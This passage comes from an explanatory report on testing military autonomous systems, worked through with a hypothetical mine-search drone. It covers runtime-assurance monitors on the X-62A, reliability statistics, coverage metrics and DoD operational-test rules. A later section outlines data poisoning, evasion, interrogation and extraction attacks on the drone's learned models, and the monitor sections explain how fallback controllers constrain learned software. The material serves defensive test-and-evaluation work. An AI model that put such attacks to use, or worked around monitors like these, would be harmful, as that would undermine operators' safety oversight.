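| The command is missing | The drone stays down after losing track of its position |
| The command itself causes danger | The drone surfaces in front of a ferry |
| The timing or order is wrong | The drone surfaces before leaving a shipping lane |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The drone stops rising just below the surface, where a ship could hit it |

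The Department of Defense cites a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. A team analysed the aircraft after it had completed its mandatory safety reviews but before it flew. They found 50 further safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. In some cases the procedures for handing control between the software and a human were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe may itself have been unsafe.

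The case suggests that the standard reviews missed many issues, but it doesn't show how many of the 50 would have led to an accident. The method gives no probabilities, and its results depend heavily on the analysts' expertise.

### Recording the software's decisions

If the drone misses a mine at sea, the sonar may have failed to image it, or the recognition software may have dismissed a clear image. The planner may have skipped a second look, or a coding error may have deleted the report. These failures look identical from the support ship, but each needs a different repair.

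Testers can distinguish them if the software records its sensor readings, its internal picture of the surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. The Department of Defense calls this cognitive instrumentation. Developers have to plan for it early, because it is hard to add to finished software and can produce an overwhelming volume of data. Even with these records, testers may see that the software gave an object a 40% chance of being a mine but not why a neural network arrived at that number.

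The National Academies committee describes how some driverless-car systems reduce the data by recording selected moments when the AI and the human driver disagree. The drone could similarly save the images that its software and a sonar operator interpret differently. Military vehicles often lack the fast, constant data links that commercial systems rely on, so the drone would probably have to store the images until it returned.

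### Runtime assurance

Testers use runtime assurance to prevent an experimental program from wrecking the vehicle. A monitor between the program and the controls continually checks the vehicle's state against a switching condition, which defines when the vehicle is too close to a limit. If the condition is met, a fallback controller takes over and carries out a simple manoeuvre, such as turning back. Engineers write the fallback controller in predictable code that they can check far more thoroughly than learned software.

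The monitor must switch to the fallback early enough for it to work. If the drone needs 30 metres to turn round and its estimated position could be wrong by 50 metres, the monitor must act at least 80 metres from the boundary. A much larger margin, such as 300 metres, would keep the drone out of much of the area it is supposed to search.

With a reliable fallback, testers can try software they don't fully understand and test it more aggressively. The Department of Defense would accept weaker evidence about the autonomy itself if a validated monitor is on board. But the monitor then needs careful testing of its own, defining every safety limit is difficult, and the monitor doesn't help the mission succeed.

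Abrupt switching can be a problem in a fast aircraft, which may need to fly close to its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler system on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test autonomy. Their software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It calculates the smallest safety margin along that predicted path, *h*, and also checks that the aircraft could complete the turn. It then blends the two sets of commands:

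command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ equals e^(−β*h*), where *h* is the margin and β determines how sharply the system intervenes. λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, so the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 when the margin reaches zero, giving the backup full control. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 60 degrees per second towards a nearby no-fly boundary, the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it, and λ is 0.9. The combined command rolls the aircraft away from the boundary at 3 degrees per second.

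In September 2024 the team flew 14 test points (planned test conditions) in five flights. A human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to push through both a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits for ten minutes, and the aircraft did not cross the no-fly boundary or the floor.

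Singletary and colleagues report success on every test point, but the force on the aircraft briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a *g*. They had simply capped the commanded force, and the real controls responded in a more complicated way than their model assumed. The aircraft also bounced gently near the altitude limits because the pilot retained some control and kept pushing. Giving the backup more authority would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot less control.

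The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft, modeled as a single point of mass flying without wind, so flights were needed to show that the method also works on a real aircraft. The flight results were encouraging, but learned software might issue combinations of commands that a human pilot would never try.

A monitor of this kind also can't detect when the software has misinterpreted its sensor data. An aircraft could stay within every limit while smoothly approaching a road that its software had misidentified as a runway. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes an additional check inside the model, which discards the model's answer unless the model has detected enough relevant features in the image. European aviation regulators have likewise proposed monitoring a model's input, output and internal representation of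 the situation.

### The X-62A flights

Machine-learning software had already flown the X-62A in close-range dogfights under Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). An interface on the aircraft passes flight data to the experimental software and uses its commands to move the control surfaces. Safety pilots on board can disconnect the software.

The work began with a simulated tournament, the AlphaDogfight Trials. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes eight finalists, chosen from entries that ranged from hand-written rules to machine learning. The competing programs, or agents, practised against one another, opponents supplied by DARPA and expert human pilots. DARPA chose dogfighting because human pilots must master its basic manoeuvres before moving on to more complicated missions.

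DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme's AI agents first flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, in early December 2022, less than three years after its algorithms had started with simulated F-16s. The agents made several flights over several days. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory, whose own agents also used the X-62A, called live flights critical for measuring the difference between the simulator and the real aircraft. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that in some of the early sorties the agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons.

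In 2023 the X-62A flew against F-16s flown by human pilots. Kohler (2024) gives the programme's own figures in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. They began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, which seems likely, they were just over a second from collision. The safety pilots never had to use the disconnect switch during the dogfights.

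The changes average nearly 5,000 lines per flight, and the teams flew several different agents, so the 21 flights are much better evidence about the test arrangements than about the skill of any one agent. This fits the aim that DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, described to reporters, which was to show that such agents could be tested safely (Defense News, *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*, 2024). Officials declined to say how often the X-62A had won, so the published results contain no measure of effectiveness.

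The teams sometimes loaded new software while the aircraft was in the air. They could work that fast partly because the X-62A has a separate safety trip system, which the Air Force Research Laboratory says let engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours. Kohler's statement about the switch covers only what the safety pilots did during the dogfights, not automatic trips or interventions on other flights.

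The dogfights continued in 2024. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists several things that the X-62A tests did not yet cover, including real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat. An agent that receives its opponent's position as clean data has an easier task than one that must first find the opponent.

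Later projects filled some of these gaps. In Have Remy, students at the Air Force's test pilot school flew agents designed to evade missiles. The software moved from a simulation engine to an F-16 simulator and then to the X-62, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Engineers reproduced its live behaviour in simulation and tested corrections within hours. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports that the students flew more than 100 test points. This is the manufacturer's account, and the number of test points doesn't measure how many missiles the agents would have escaped.

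In April 2026 the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to intercept another aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. This largely resolves the complaint about real sensors, at least for infrared, but reaching a target is easier than fighting one that jams and manoeuvres. A parallel series of flights tested whether the aircraft could follow an AI's commands without exceeding limits set by its users, according to ExecutiveGov. The 2024 trials with a human pilot had left that question open.

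Both campaigns took place during a larger upgrade to the aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* lists a new radar, more computing power and modern communications among the planned additions. The Air Force still described the upgrade as unfinished in August 2026, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The new equipment should let testers study how agents combine data from several sensors, including when the sensors disagree.

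## How many trials are enough

The mine-search drone passes its sea trial if it finds at least 18 of 20 dummy mines. Suppose its true rate, the share it would find over thousands of similar mines, is the required 90%. If each result is independent of the others, the drone will still fail about one trial in three by chance. A worse drone with a true rate of 80% will pass about one trial in five. After a score of 18 out of 20, testers can claim with 90% confidence only that the true rate is above about 75%. Even after a perfect score, they can claim with the same confidence only that it is above about 89%.

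### Successes in a row

The simplest test plan allows no failures. If a drone succeeds with probability *p* on each trial, and no trial affects another, it succeeds on *n* trials in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. Testers want a substandard drone to get through only rarely. For a confidence level *C*, they choose *n* so that a drone with a true rate of only *p* would pass with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

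*p*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials (the inequality reverses because ln *p* is negative):

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln *p*

To show a success rate of at least 90% with 90% confidence, testers need 22 successes in a row (ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 = 21.9, rounded up). To show at least 99% with 95% confidence, they need 299.

If the plan allows one failure, the drone can also pass by failing on any one of the *n* trials, which adds a term:

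*p*ⁿ + *n*(1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*

For 90% reliability at 90% confidence, the left side is 0.104 with 37 trials and 0.095 with 38, so testers need 38. The table gives the number of trials for some common plans, from the *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) by ASTM, an American standards body.

| Success rate to show | Confidence | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
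|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 | 38 | 52 |
| 90% | 95% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The confidence level describes the test plan. At 90% (or 95%) confidence, a drone no better than the stated rate would pass at most 10% (or 5%) of the time. This does not mean that a particular drone that passes has a 90% (or 95%) probability of being good enough.

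Plans that allow no failures require the fewest trials, but ASTM warns that they often reject good products. A drone with a true success rate of 95%, well above the requirement, has only a 32% chance of 22 straight successes. Its chance of passing rises to 43% under the 38-trial plan and 51% under the 52-trial plan. A contractor who is confident in the drone should therefore probably prefer the longer test.

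Testers also have to set the number of trials in advance. If they keep going until they see 22 successes in a row, almost any drone will eventually pass.

These numbers are hard to reach with real aircraft. In 2024 the safety software on the X-62A succeeded on all 14 of its test points. If those are treated as independent trials of the same thing, they show with 90% confidence only that the success rate is at least 85%. This calculation understates the evidence, because the test points differed from one another and the team also had a mathematical argument for the software. But the flights alone could not have shown that the software almost never fails.

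Testers cannot run enough trials to show that a failure is very rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a given limit takes roughly three divided by that limit in failure-free trials. To show that the drone surfaces in front of a ship on fewer than one mission in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean missions. At 20 hours each, that is 68 years of continuous searching. Such a claim has to rest mostly on other evidence, such as hazard analysis and a well-tested safety monitor.

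### Many mines on one sortie

Suppose the drone makes four sorties, encounters ten mines on each, and finds 39 of the 40. It has nominally passed the 38-trial plan with two trials to spare. But the ten mines on each sortie shared the same current, water and sonar settings, so a single cause may affect several results. A crosscurrent that blurs the images could make the drone miss several mines on one sortie, and calm, clear water could help it find all ten on another.

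Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each sortie has *m* mines and the correlation between two results from the same sortie is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match), then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With ten mines per sortie and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 40 mines therefore carry about as much information as 14 independent ones (40 / 2.8). If the drone had found every mine, the result would support a detection rate of about 85%, whereas 40 independent finds would have supported 94%.

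Laying more mines barely helps, because at this correlation four sorties are equivalent to at most 4 / 0.2 = 20 independent trials, however many mines the drone meets. The shortest plan in the table needs 22. Seven sorties with ten mines each would be equivalent to 25. Testers who can afford only 40 mines would learn most by spreading them over as many days and places as possible, although an extra day at sea costs far more than an extra dummy mine.

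The correlation of 0.2 is invented, which is a weakness of the method. Four sorties are too few to estimate it, especially when the drone misses only one mine. The formula is also an approximation when failures are this rare. A sensible report would give the results for each sortie and repeat the calculation for a range of correlations. Raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces the number of effective trials from about 28 to seven.

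*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several further reasons to expect failures to cluster in software. The inputs that make a program fail tend to lie close together, so a vehicle that encounters one may keep encountering others for a while. One failure can also corrupt the program's memory and cause the next, or operating conditions can grow steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into worsening weather.

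Salako and Zhao find that, in some cases, a tester should have less confidence after a spotless record than after a record with a few isolated failures. A long unbroken run of successes fits a reliable system, but it also fits a system that stays in a good state for a long time and then in a bad one. If the system fails once and succeeds on the next try, the tester learns that failures don't persist. However, they also find that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim. Assuming that trials are independent is harmless in some of their cases, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

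### Too many combinations of conditions

The calculations so far have assumed that every trial is run under the same conditions, but the drone has to work in many different ones. Suppose its testers pick six factors: depth, seabed, current speed, current direction, number of rocks and shape of mine. With three settings each, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations. One 20-hour search of each combination would take 20 months without a break, and a single search would show very little about the success rate under that combination.

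An autonomous system can face many more than six factors. The Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly units, each with many factors of its own, and estimates that a system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations. Twenty factors with three settings each give about 3.5 billion combinations.

In a designed experiment, testers change several factors at once in a balanced pattern. The grid below shows nine searches that cover three of the drone's factors. Each cell gives the current for one search.

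| Depth | Sand | Firm mud | Sand and mud mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | No current | 0.5 knots | 1 knot |
| 30 metres | 0.5 knots | 1 knot | No current |
| 50 metres | 1 knot | No current | 0.5 knots |

Testing every combination would take 27 searches. Analysts estimate the effect of depth by comparing the three searches at 10 metres with the three at 50 metres. Both groups include every seabed once and every current once, so those influences roughly cancel out. Analysts can use the same nine searches to compare seabeds and currents. With a standard design of 18 searches, they can estimate the separate effect of each of the six factors.

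The saving depends on the factors acting mostly separately. Suppose a one-knot current spoils the sonar images only over mud. The only search in the grid that combines that current with mud is at 30 metres, so the average for 30 metres drops and analysts may blame the depth. They need a larger design to tell the two explanations apart.

Analysts also have to assume that performance between the tested settings resembles performance at those settings, which is much safer to assume for an engine than for perception software. Porter and colleagues argue that testers can't infer anything about untested scenarios if the system is a black box. They recommend obtaining a model of what drives the system's decisions, checking it, and then using it to choose the test points. This seems right in principle, but nobody may be able to supply such a model for a large neural network.

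### Covering every pair

Testers sometimes care less about average effects than about finding the combination of settings that makes the drone fail. They can then use a covering array, a list of tests that includes every combination of settings for any two factors (or any three, or more) at least once. A classical balanced design has to include each combination equally often, so a covering array is never larger and is often smaller, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2016). NIST gives the example of a program with ten effects that a user can turn on or off. There are 1,024 combinations of all ten, but 13 tests are enough to include every combination of settings for any three.

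The drone's six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of settings, making 135 in all. Each search covers 15 of them, one per pair. Covering all 135 therefore takes at least nine searches, but the smallest array that does so has 12.

The case for testing only small combinations of factors rests on studies that NIST carried out between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most software failures, progressively fewer involved three or more, and nearly all involved six or fewer. In several later studies, tests covering all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing had found.

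Testing every pair of conditions still leaves most three-way combinations untested. The drone's factors have 540 three-way combinations and each search includes 20 of them, so 12 searches cover at most 240, or 44%. For example, no search in the grid above combines 50 metres of water, mud and a one-knot current, so the tests would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

There is less reason to expect NIST's pattern in learned software. A conventional program might fail on a combination of two listed inputs, such as an altitude of zero and a volume below some limit. A neural network may misread an image because of a faint texture that nobody listed as a factor. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) therefore uses covering arrays for factors with a few distinct settings and a separate search for failures across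 continuous factors, such as speed.

A covering array also typically tries each combination only once or twice. That may be enough for a program that always gives the same output for the same input. But if the drone fails half the time in some combination, one search has an even chance of missing the problem. Five searches would reduce that chance to about 3%. Searches are easier to repeat in simulation, so it makes sense to run the larger arrays there.

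### Comparing test conditions with real ones

Combinations can also help measure how well a set of tests represents the place where the drone will work. Combinatorial coverage is the proportion of possible combinations that appear in the tests. The 12 searches cover 100% of pairs and at most 44% of trios.

For conventional software, engineers often measure how much of the code their tests have run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, which runs much the same code for every image. NIST suggests that coverage of the inputs may be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate.

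However, many possible combinations may never occur where the drone is going, and real conditions may include some that the testers left out. A better measure compares two sets of data. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes one, set-difference coverage, which here would be

share missing = combinations in the real data but not in the tests / all combinations in the real data

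Suppose a survey of the waters where the navy plans to use the drone finds 120 pairs of conditions, and earlier sea trials included 96 of them. The trials missed 24 of the 120 pairs, or 20%, and testers would have a list of those pairs to check for problems first. Testers can compare the software's training and test images in the same way.

The measure requires testers to sort continuous quantities into bands, which can hide an important boundary. If they put all currents between 0.5 and 1 knot in one band, a trial at 0.6 knots counts as covering 0.8 knots, even if the drone's recognition rate falls sharply between the two. The measure also doesn't account for how often each combination occurs, or for anything that nobody thought to record, such as drag marks beside the dummy mines.

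Choosing the factors is even harder for images, because a single pixel means little. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) acknowledges that researchers have criticised the use of coverage on deep learning. It has software first learn a more compact description of each image, so that gaps in coverage better indicate where the classifier will make mistakes. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, pursued the same idea in research for DOT&E. At present, coverage is probably most useful for finding gaps. A high score shows that testers tried the conditions it covers, but not that the drone works in them.

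### Growth curves

During development, engineers fix faults as trials reveal them, so the success rate keeps changing. A reliability growth curve estimates how fast the system is improving. The best-known version is the Crow-AMSAA model, named after the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army analysis office where he developed it. Engineers now also use it for cars and aircraft, and *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) adapts it to driverless vehicles.

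In this model, the expected number of failures after *t* hours of testing is

*N*(*t*) = λ*t*^β

where λ sets the overall scale and β describes the trend. If β is 1, failures arrive at a steady rate. If it is below 1, they become rarer as testing goes on, and if it is above 1 the system is getting worse.

Suppose the drone has failed 20 times in 400 hours and the pattern of failures gives a β of 0.6. Dividing 400 by 20 gives a cumulative average of 20 hours between failures. But that average includes early faults that engineers have since fixed. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve:

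λβ*t*^(β−1) = β*N*(*t*)/*t* = 0.6 × 20 / 400 = 0.03 failures per hour

The current mean time between failures is therefore 1 / 0.03, or about 33 hours. The curve implies about nine failures in the first 100 hours and three in the last 100.

Managers can extend the curve to estimate when a system will be good enough. If the trend holds, the drone will average 44 hours between failures after 800 hours of testing and will need about 1,100 hours in total to reach an average of 50. The Department of Defense suggests plotting losses of control and incorrect decisions in the same way, to show when a programme is falling behind. These forecasts are rough because, with only 20 failures, β could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, which would put the drone's current average time between failures anywhere from 50 hours down to 25.

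The model suits a machine whose engineers can replace a leaking seal without changing anything else. Retraining learned software, however, can change its response to every image. Developers might add pictures of gravel to the training data to improve detection there, and find that the drone now misses mines on sand. The failure rate would then jump, which a smooth curve can't represent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that reliability need not improve steadily and concludes that each version of a driverless car's software needs some road testing of its own.

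Testers can also distort the growth curve by accident. Finding mines among rocks is much harder than finding them on flat sand, so the drone will appear to improve if the team moves to an easier site and to get worse if the team sensibly moves to a harder one. Most growth models don't account for such changes. They also tend to assume that engineers will eventually remove nearly all the faults. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) doubts this for AI, whose performance depends more on its surroundings. The drone's detection rate may level off at 92% because the other 8% of mines look exactly like rocks to its sonar.

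Companies testing driverless cars in California must report their mileage and each disengagement, when a car leaves autonomous mode. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) fitted growth-type models to these reports, using disengagements as a stand-in for failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, examined 479 disengagements from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as the simple model assumed, perhaps because disengagements came in clusters. After a correction for this extra variation, the fall was no longer distinguishable from chance. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement after the same correction, and Zoox showed no trend with or without it.

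Pan and colleagues would keep growth models but treat every retraining as a repair and include the software version as a factor in the analysis. The models could then account for a jump in the failure rate when the version changes. With weekly updates, though, each version might get only a few hours at sea, too few to estimate anything about that version separately.

### Evidence from earlier versions

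No programme could finish testing if every update invalidated all earlier results, but testers who pool results across updates may be averaging over versions of the drone that behave differently. A developer's assurance that "nothing much changed" isn't enough, because retraining on identical data can produce a different model, as the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) notes.

One practical check is to run both versions on the same stored images. Suppose they agree on 1,960 out of 2,000, and the new version is right on 34 of the 40 where they differ. Testers could reasonably carry over most of what they had learned about recognition. If the versions disagreed on 400, including many sandy scenes that the retraining was not supposed to affect, the old sea trials would count for much less. The check applies only to recognition, because a few changed answers can send the drone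 along a different route. (Official rules on when to repeat operational tests are a separate matter.)

A system that keeps learning while in use may slowly lose skills it rarely needs, and the Department of Defense describes test results for such a system as only "a snapshot". Pooling its test results over several months would be hard to justify without regularly retesting the system on a fixed set of tasks.

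### Counting simulated missions

The Department of Defense wants operational evaluators to use simulation results as well as data from real trials. Freeman and colleagues developed Bayesian methods for combining the two. In a Bayesian analysis, testers first assign a probability to each plausible success rate, then update those probabilities as results come in.

It is difficult to decide how much a simulated mission should count. Suppose the drone succeeds on 950 of 1,000 simulated missions and 11 of 12 real ones. The table shows the resulting probability that its true success rate exceeds 90%, assuming testers initially treat all rates as equally likely.

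| Treatment of the 1,000 simulated missions | Probability that the true rate exceeds 90% |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 38% |
| Count them as 20 real missions | 65% |
| Count them in full | Over 99.9% |

Counting each simulated run as a full trial is clearly wrong. A thousand runs give a precise estimate of how often the drone succeeds in the simulator, but they all share the simulator's errors. Their results are therefore correlated, much like those for ten mines on one sortie, and the design effect applies here too. With a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 or even a million simulated missions provide about as much information as 20 independent ones.

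Analysts can base the weight given to simulated results on how well the simulator has predicted earlier sea trials, and some methods estimate it from the agreement between simulated and real results. With 12 real missions, any such estimate will be uncertain. An evaluator should at least publish the answer under several weights, because a decision-maker who sees only "65%" can't tell that the figure depends on someone's judgement about the simulator.

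Testers can also limit how much they assume at the start. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao use, an assessor states only a belief that the evidence can support, then calculates the most pessimistic result consistent with it. Suppose design reviews and simulations make an assessor 80% confident that the drone fails on no more than 2% of missions. If missions are independent, ten straight successes at sea then give at least 90% confidence that it fails on no more than 10%. The zero-failure rule requires 22. If the assessor can justify only 50% confidence at the start, the drone needs 26 straight successes.

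## How operational testing judges a system in its users' hands

Up to this point, engineers have operated the mine-search drone. They know its quirks, choose when to launch it and can often tell from one line of its log that something is wrong. In an operational test, the navy hands the drone to an ordinary minehunting detachment, gives the sailors a realistic mission and has an opposing force try to disrupt it. Evaluators from the service's independent test agency judge whether the sailors completed the mission.

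Operational testing follows the same general process for a drone as for a truck or a radar. In December 2024 the Department of Defense issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which sets out what autonomy and AI add to operational and live-fire tests.

### Planning the test

The operational test agency writes a detailed plan for its test, to fit the programme office's master plan. DOT&E approves the agency's plan if the programme is on its oversight list, though it now has far fewer staff to read such plans.

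Much of the manual's new material concerns data. The master plan must include a "model card" for each AI model, which lists its intended use, limitations and test scores, and "data cards", which describe where the data came from and how people labelled them. In its own plan, the test agency must state how the test data relate to the training data, which data are synthetic, and when the developers train their models, including whether they do so during the test. If the developers retrain the drone's software partway through the test, the sailors will use different versions of it before and after.

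Evaluators can do little of this without the contractor's records. The Department of Defense therefore has test agencies help write the contract so that it gives them access to the training data, the trained models and the settings used in training. A programme office that signs a contract without these terms may have to buy the access later.

Just before the test, the agency holds a readiness review. For the drone, reviewers would check whether the software is the version the fleet will receive, whether the sailors have taken the normal training course, and whether the survey team has recorded where every dummy mine lies. Agencies decide when to repeat the review based on the risks to the mission and any major disruption to the programme. A new recognition model arriving a week before the test would be a good reason to repeat the review.

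### The crew, the opponent and the records

In an operational test, the system might be operated by a detachment of six sailors, two of whom joined last month, working at night from a small boat. The contractor's staff should not help them, because sailors on a real mission couldn't ask for that help.

The opposing force might lay decoys among the mines and jam the satellite navigation signals the drone uses when it surfaces. If its members notice that the drone always surfaces at the same place, they might wait there with a net. The test plan has to identify accidental or hostile conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, and prioritize testing them.

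Evaluators record what the drone sensed, how its software interpreted the data, what it did and how the sailors responded. They must also document unexpected outcomes, including harmless ones. If the drone circles a buoy for ten minutes, the mission may still succeed, but the same fault could be serious in a busy channel.

### Data withheld from the developers

The Department of Defense distinguishes four sets of data. Developers use a training set to teach the model and a validation set to adjust it. Developers and testers share a test set so that they measure the finished model in the same way. The operational test agency keeps an independent test set that the developers never see and that must not contain any examples from the other three.

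The independent test set should represent the conditions of real missions. It should include examples like those in training, new kinds of examples, and some faulty inputs, such as a sonar image with half its lines missing. It may contain synthetic data.

Suppose the drone's independent set has 1,000 images of mines, 600 from familiar types of seabed and 400 from new ones. The software recognises 570 of the familiar images (95%) and 280 of the new ones (70%), or 85% overall. The overall figure depends on the mix of images the testers chose. If a tenth of the mines on real missions lie on unfamiliar seabed, the software would recognise 92.5% of them. The two figures for familiar and new seabed are more useful to a commander, who may know what the seabed is like.

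Keeping the test data secret is hard. The programme manager, who wants the drone to pass, must work with the test agencies to set up the "trusted agent" who helps maintain the test sets. Evaluators also reveal a little about the data each time they report a result. Once they tell the developers that the software fails on weedy gravel, the developers will collect pictures of it, and that part of the set will no longer be much of a surprise. The manual lists enlarging the independent set over time as an option, which should help if the additions differ in kind from the existing data.

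### Testing the sailors and the drone together

The sailors can change the result in either direction. Suppose the detachment must find 18 of 20 dummy mines and the drone reports 19, but a tired operator reviewing its images dismisses two as rocks. The detachment has found 17 and failed, although the drone alone would have passed. A good operator might instead have noticed the mine that the software missed.

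The Department of Defense wants evaluators to measure how often the system performs its assigned tasks correctly and how often it does something unintended. The drone might, for example, search the same strip twice or surface for no reason. Evaluators also measure the system's response time and how much work it can handle, and check whether the instructions and other resources are good enough for users to run and maintain it.

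Evaluators must also find out how well users can predict and interpret what the machine does, especially when it leaves its expected limits. The manual doesn't prescribe a method, but evaluators could ask the operators at 60 moments during the test what the drone will do next. Suppose the operators are right 50 of the 52 times the drone is following its normal search pattern, but only four of the eight times it is doing something else. Their overall accuracy would be 90%. Eight questions are too few for a precise figure, but the operators would evidently understand the drone least when they are most likely to need to intervene.

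To test recovery from surprises, evaluators might make the drone drift off course without warning and time how long the operator takes to notice and stop it. A drone drifting at two metres per second towards a shipping lane 100 metres away would reach it in 50 seconds. An operator who took 90 seconds would be too late, even if the stop button worked perfectly.

The manual also lists confidence between the user and the system as something to evaluate. High confidence can be misplaced, since a crew may trust a drone as much on gravel, where it misses 30% of the mines, as on sand. It would make sense to compare the crew's confidence with the drone's results in each set of conditions.

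### Attacks on data and models

An enemy can attack the drone with a net or an explosive, as it could any undersea vehicle, but it can also attack what the software has learned. The Department of Defense requires live-fire testing to include attacks by data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction, and to consider the data, the model and the sensors as possible targets.

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data that developers use. For example, an enemy might publish sonar images of its own mines labelled as rocks, hoping that a contractor collects them. Evaluators could study the danger by training a copy of the software with 1% of its images mislabelled and measuring how many more mines it misses. In evasion, the attacker deceives the finished software, perhaps by covering mines so that they look like boulders on sonar.

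Interrogation means querying a model to learn how it responds. An enemy who captured a drone could show it thousands of images and find out which mines it overlooks. The manual defines extraction only as retrieving information from data using AI. For the drone, this presumably means that someone could recover some of the training images and learn which waters the navy had surveyed.

Evaluators use these attacks, along with physical ones, to judge survivability. They would skip lethality for the drone because it carries no weapon.

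### Why a system can pass at sea and fail here

Suppose the drone averages 33 hours between failures. During developmental trials, the contractor's engineers needed one hour to get it working again, so it was available 33 / (33 + 1) = 97% of the time. The sailors, who have a handbook but no access to the source code, need 12 hours, so availability falls to 33 / (33 + 12) = 73%. The drone fails just as often as before, but a commander who needs it tomorrow morning has about one chance in four of finding it out of action.

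Evaluators might therefore find the drone effective but unsuitable. They might also find it ineffective for a reason no specification covered. For example, the drone may raise few false alarms on an empty range, but the opposing force's decoys could trigger so many that the sailors spend all night checking them.

In both cases the developmental results were correct, but engineers had measured the drone with expert operators and no enemy, against criteria written years earlier. Better fault messages and a longer training course might shorten the repair time without any change to the autonomy, but handling the decoys might require a new sonar.

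An operational test usually has too few missions to measure a success rate precisely, so the evaluators' explanation of each failure can matter more than the score. The Department of Defense asks evaluators to give evidence and reasoning about performance across the full range of conditions, including those the test didn't cover. They must also consider safety, security, how well people can interpret the model's decisions, and the department's five ethical principles for AI. Success in an operational test can support a technology readiness level of 9.

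### Test rules for autonomous weapons

The drone is unarmed, so Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not cover it. The directive also excludes mines, unguided munitions and autonomous cyber tools. The navy might also want an uncrewed patrol boat that detects uncrewed boats packed with explosives and fires at them. If the patrol boat, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, it is an autonomous weapon system, even if an operator can override it. If it can engage only the particular boats that an operator has selected, it is semi-autonomous.

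Both kinds of weapon must go through rigorous developmental and operational testing, however they are bought and whether or not a Pentagon test office oversees them. The tests must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and analysts must look for unanticipated behaviour. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the autonomy using new data. This helps if, for example, the enemy repaints its boats, but each change must also be tested.

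The directive aims to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. A patrol boat that never fired would not hit a fishing boat by mistake, but it would also fail to meet those objectives. The directive doesn't specify what level is acceptable, but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds.

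After the first operational test, any further changes to the system need testing to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools where feasible and must look for new "operating states". The table shows which changes of state the patrol boat's software allows.

| Current state | Can go to patrol | Can go to track | Can go to engage | Can go to hold fire |
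|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | – | Yes | No | Yes |
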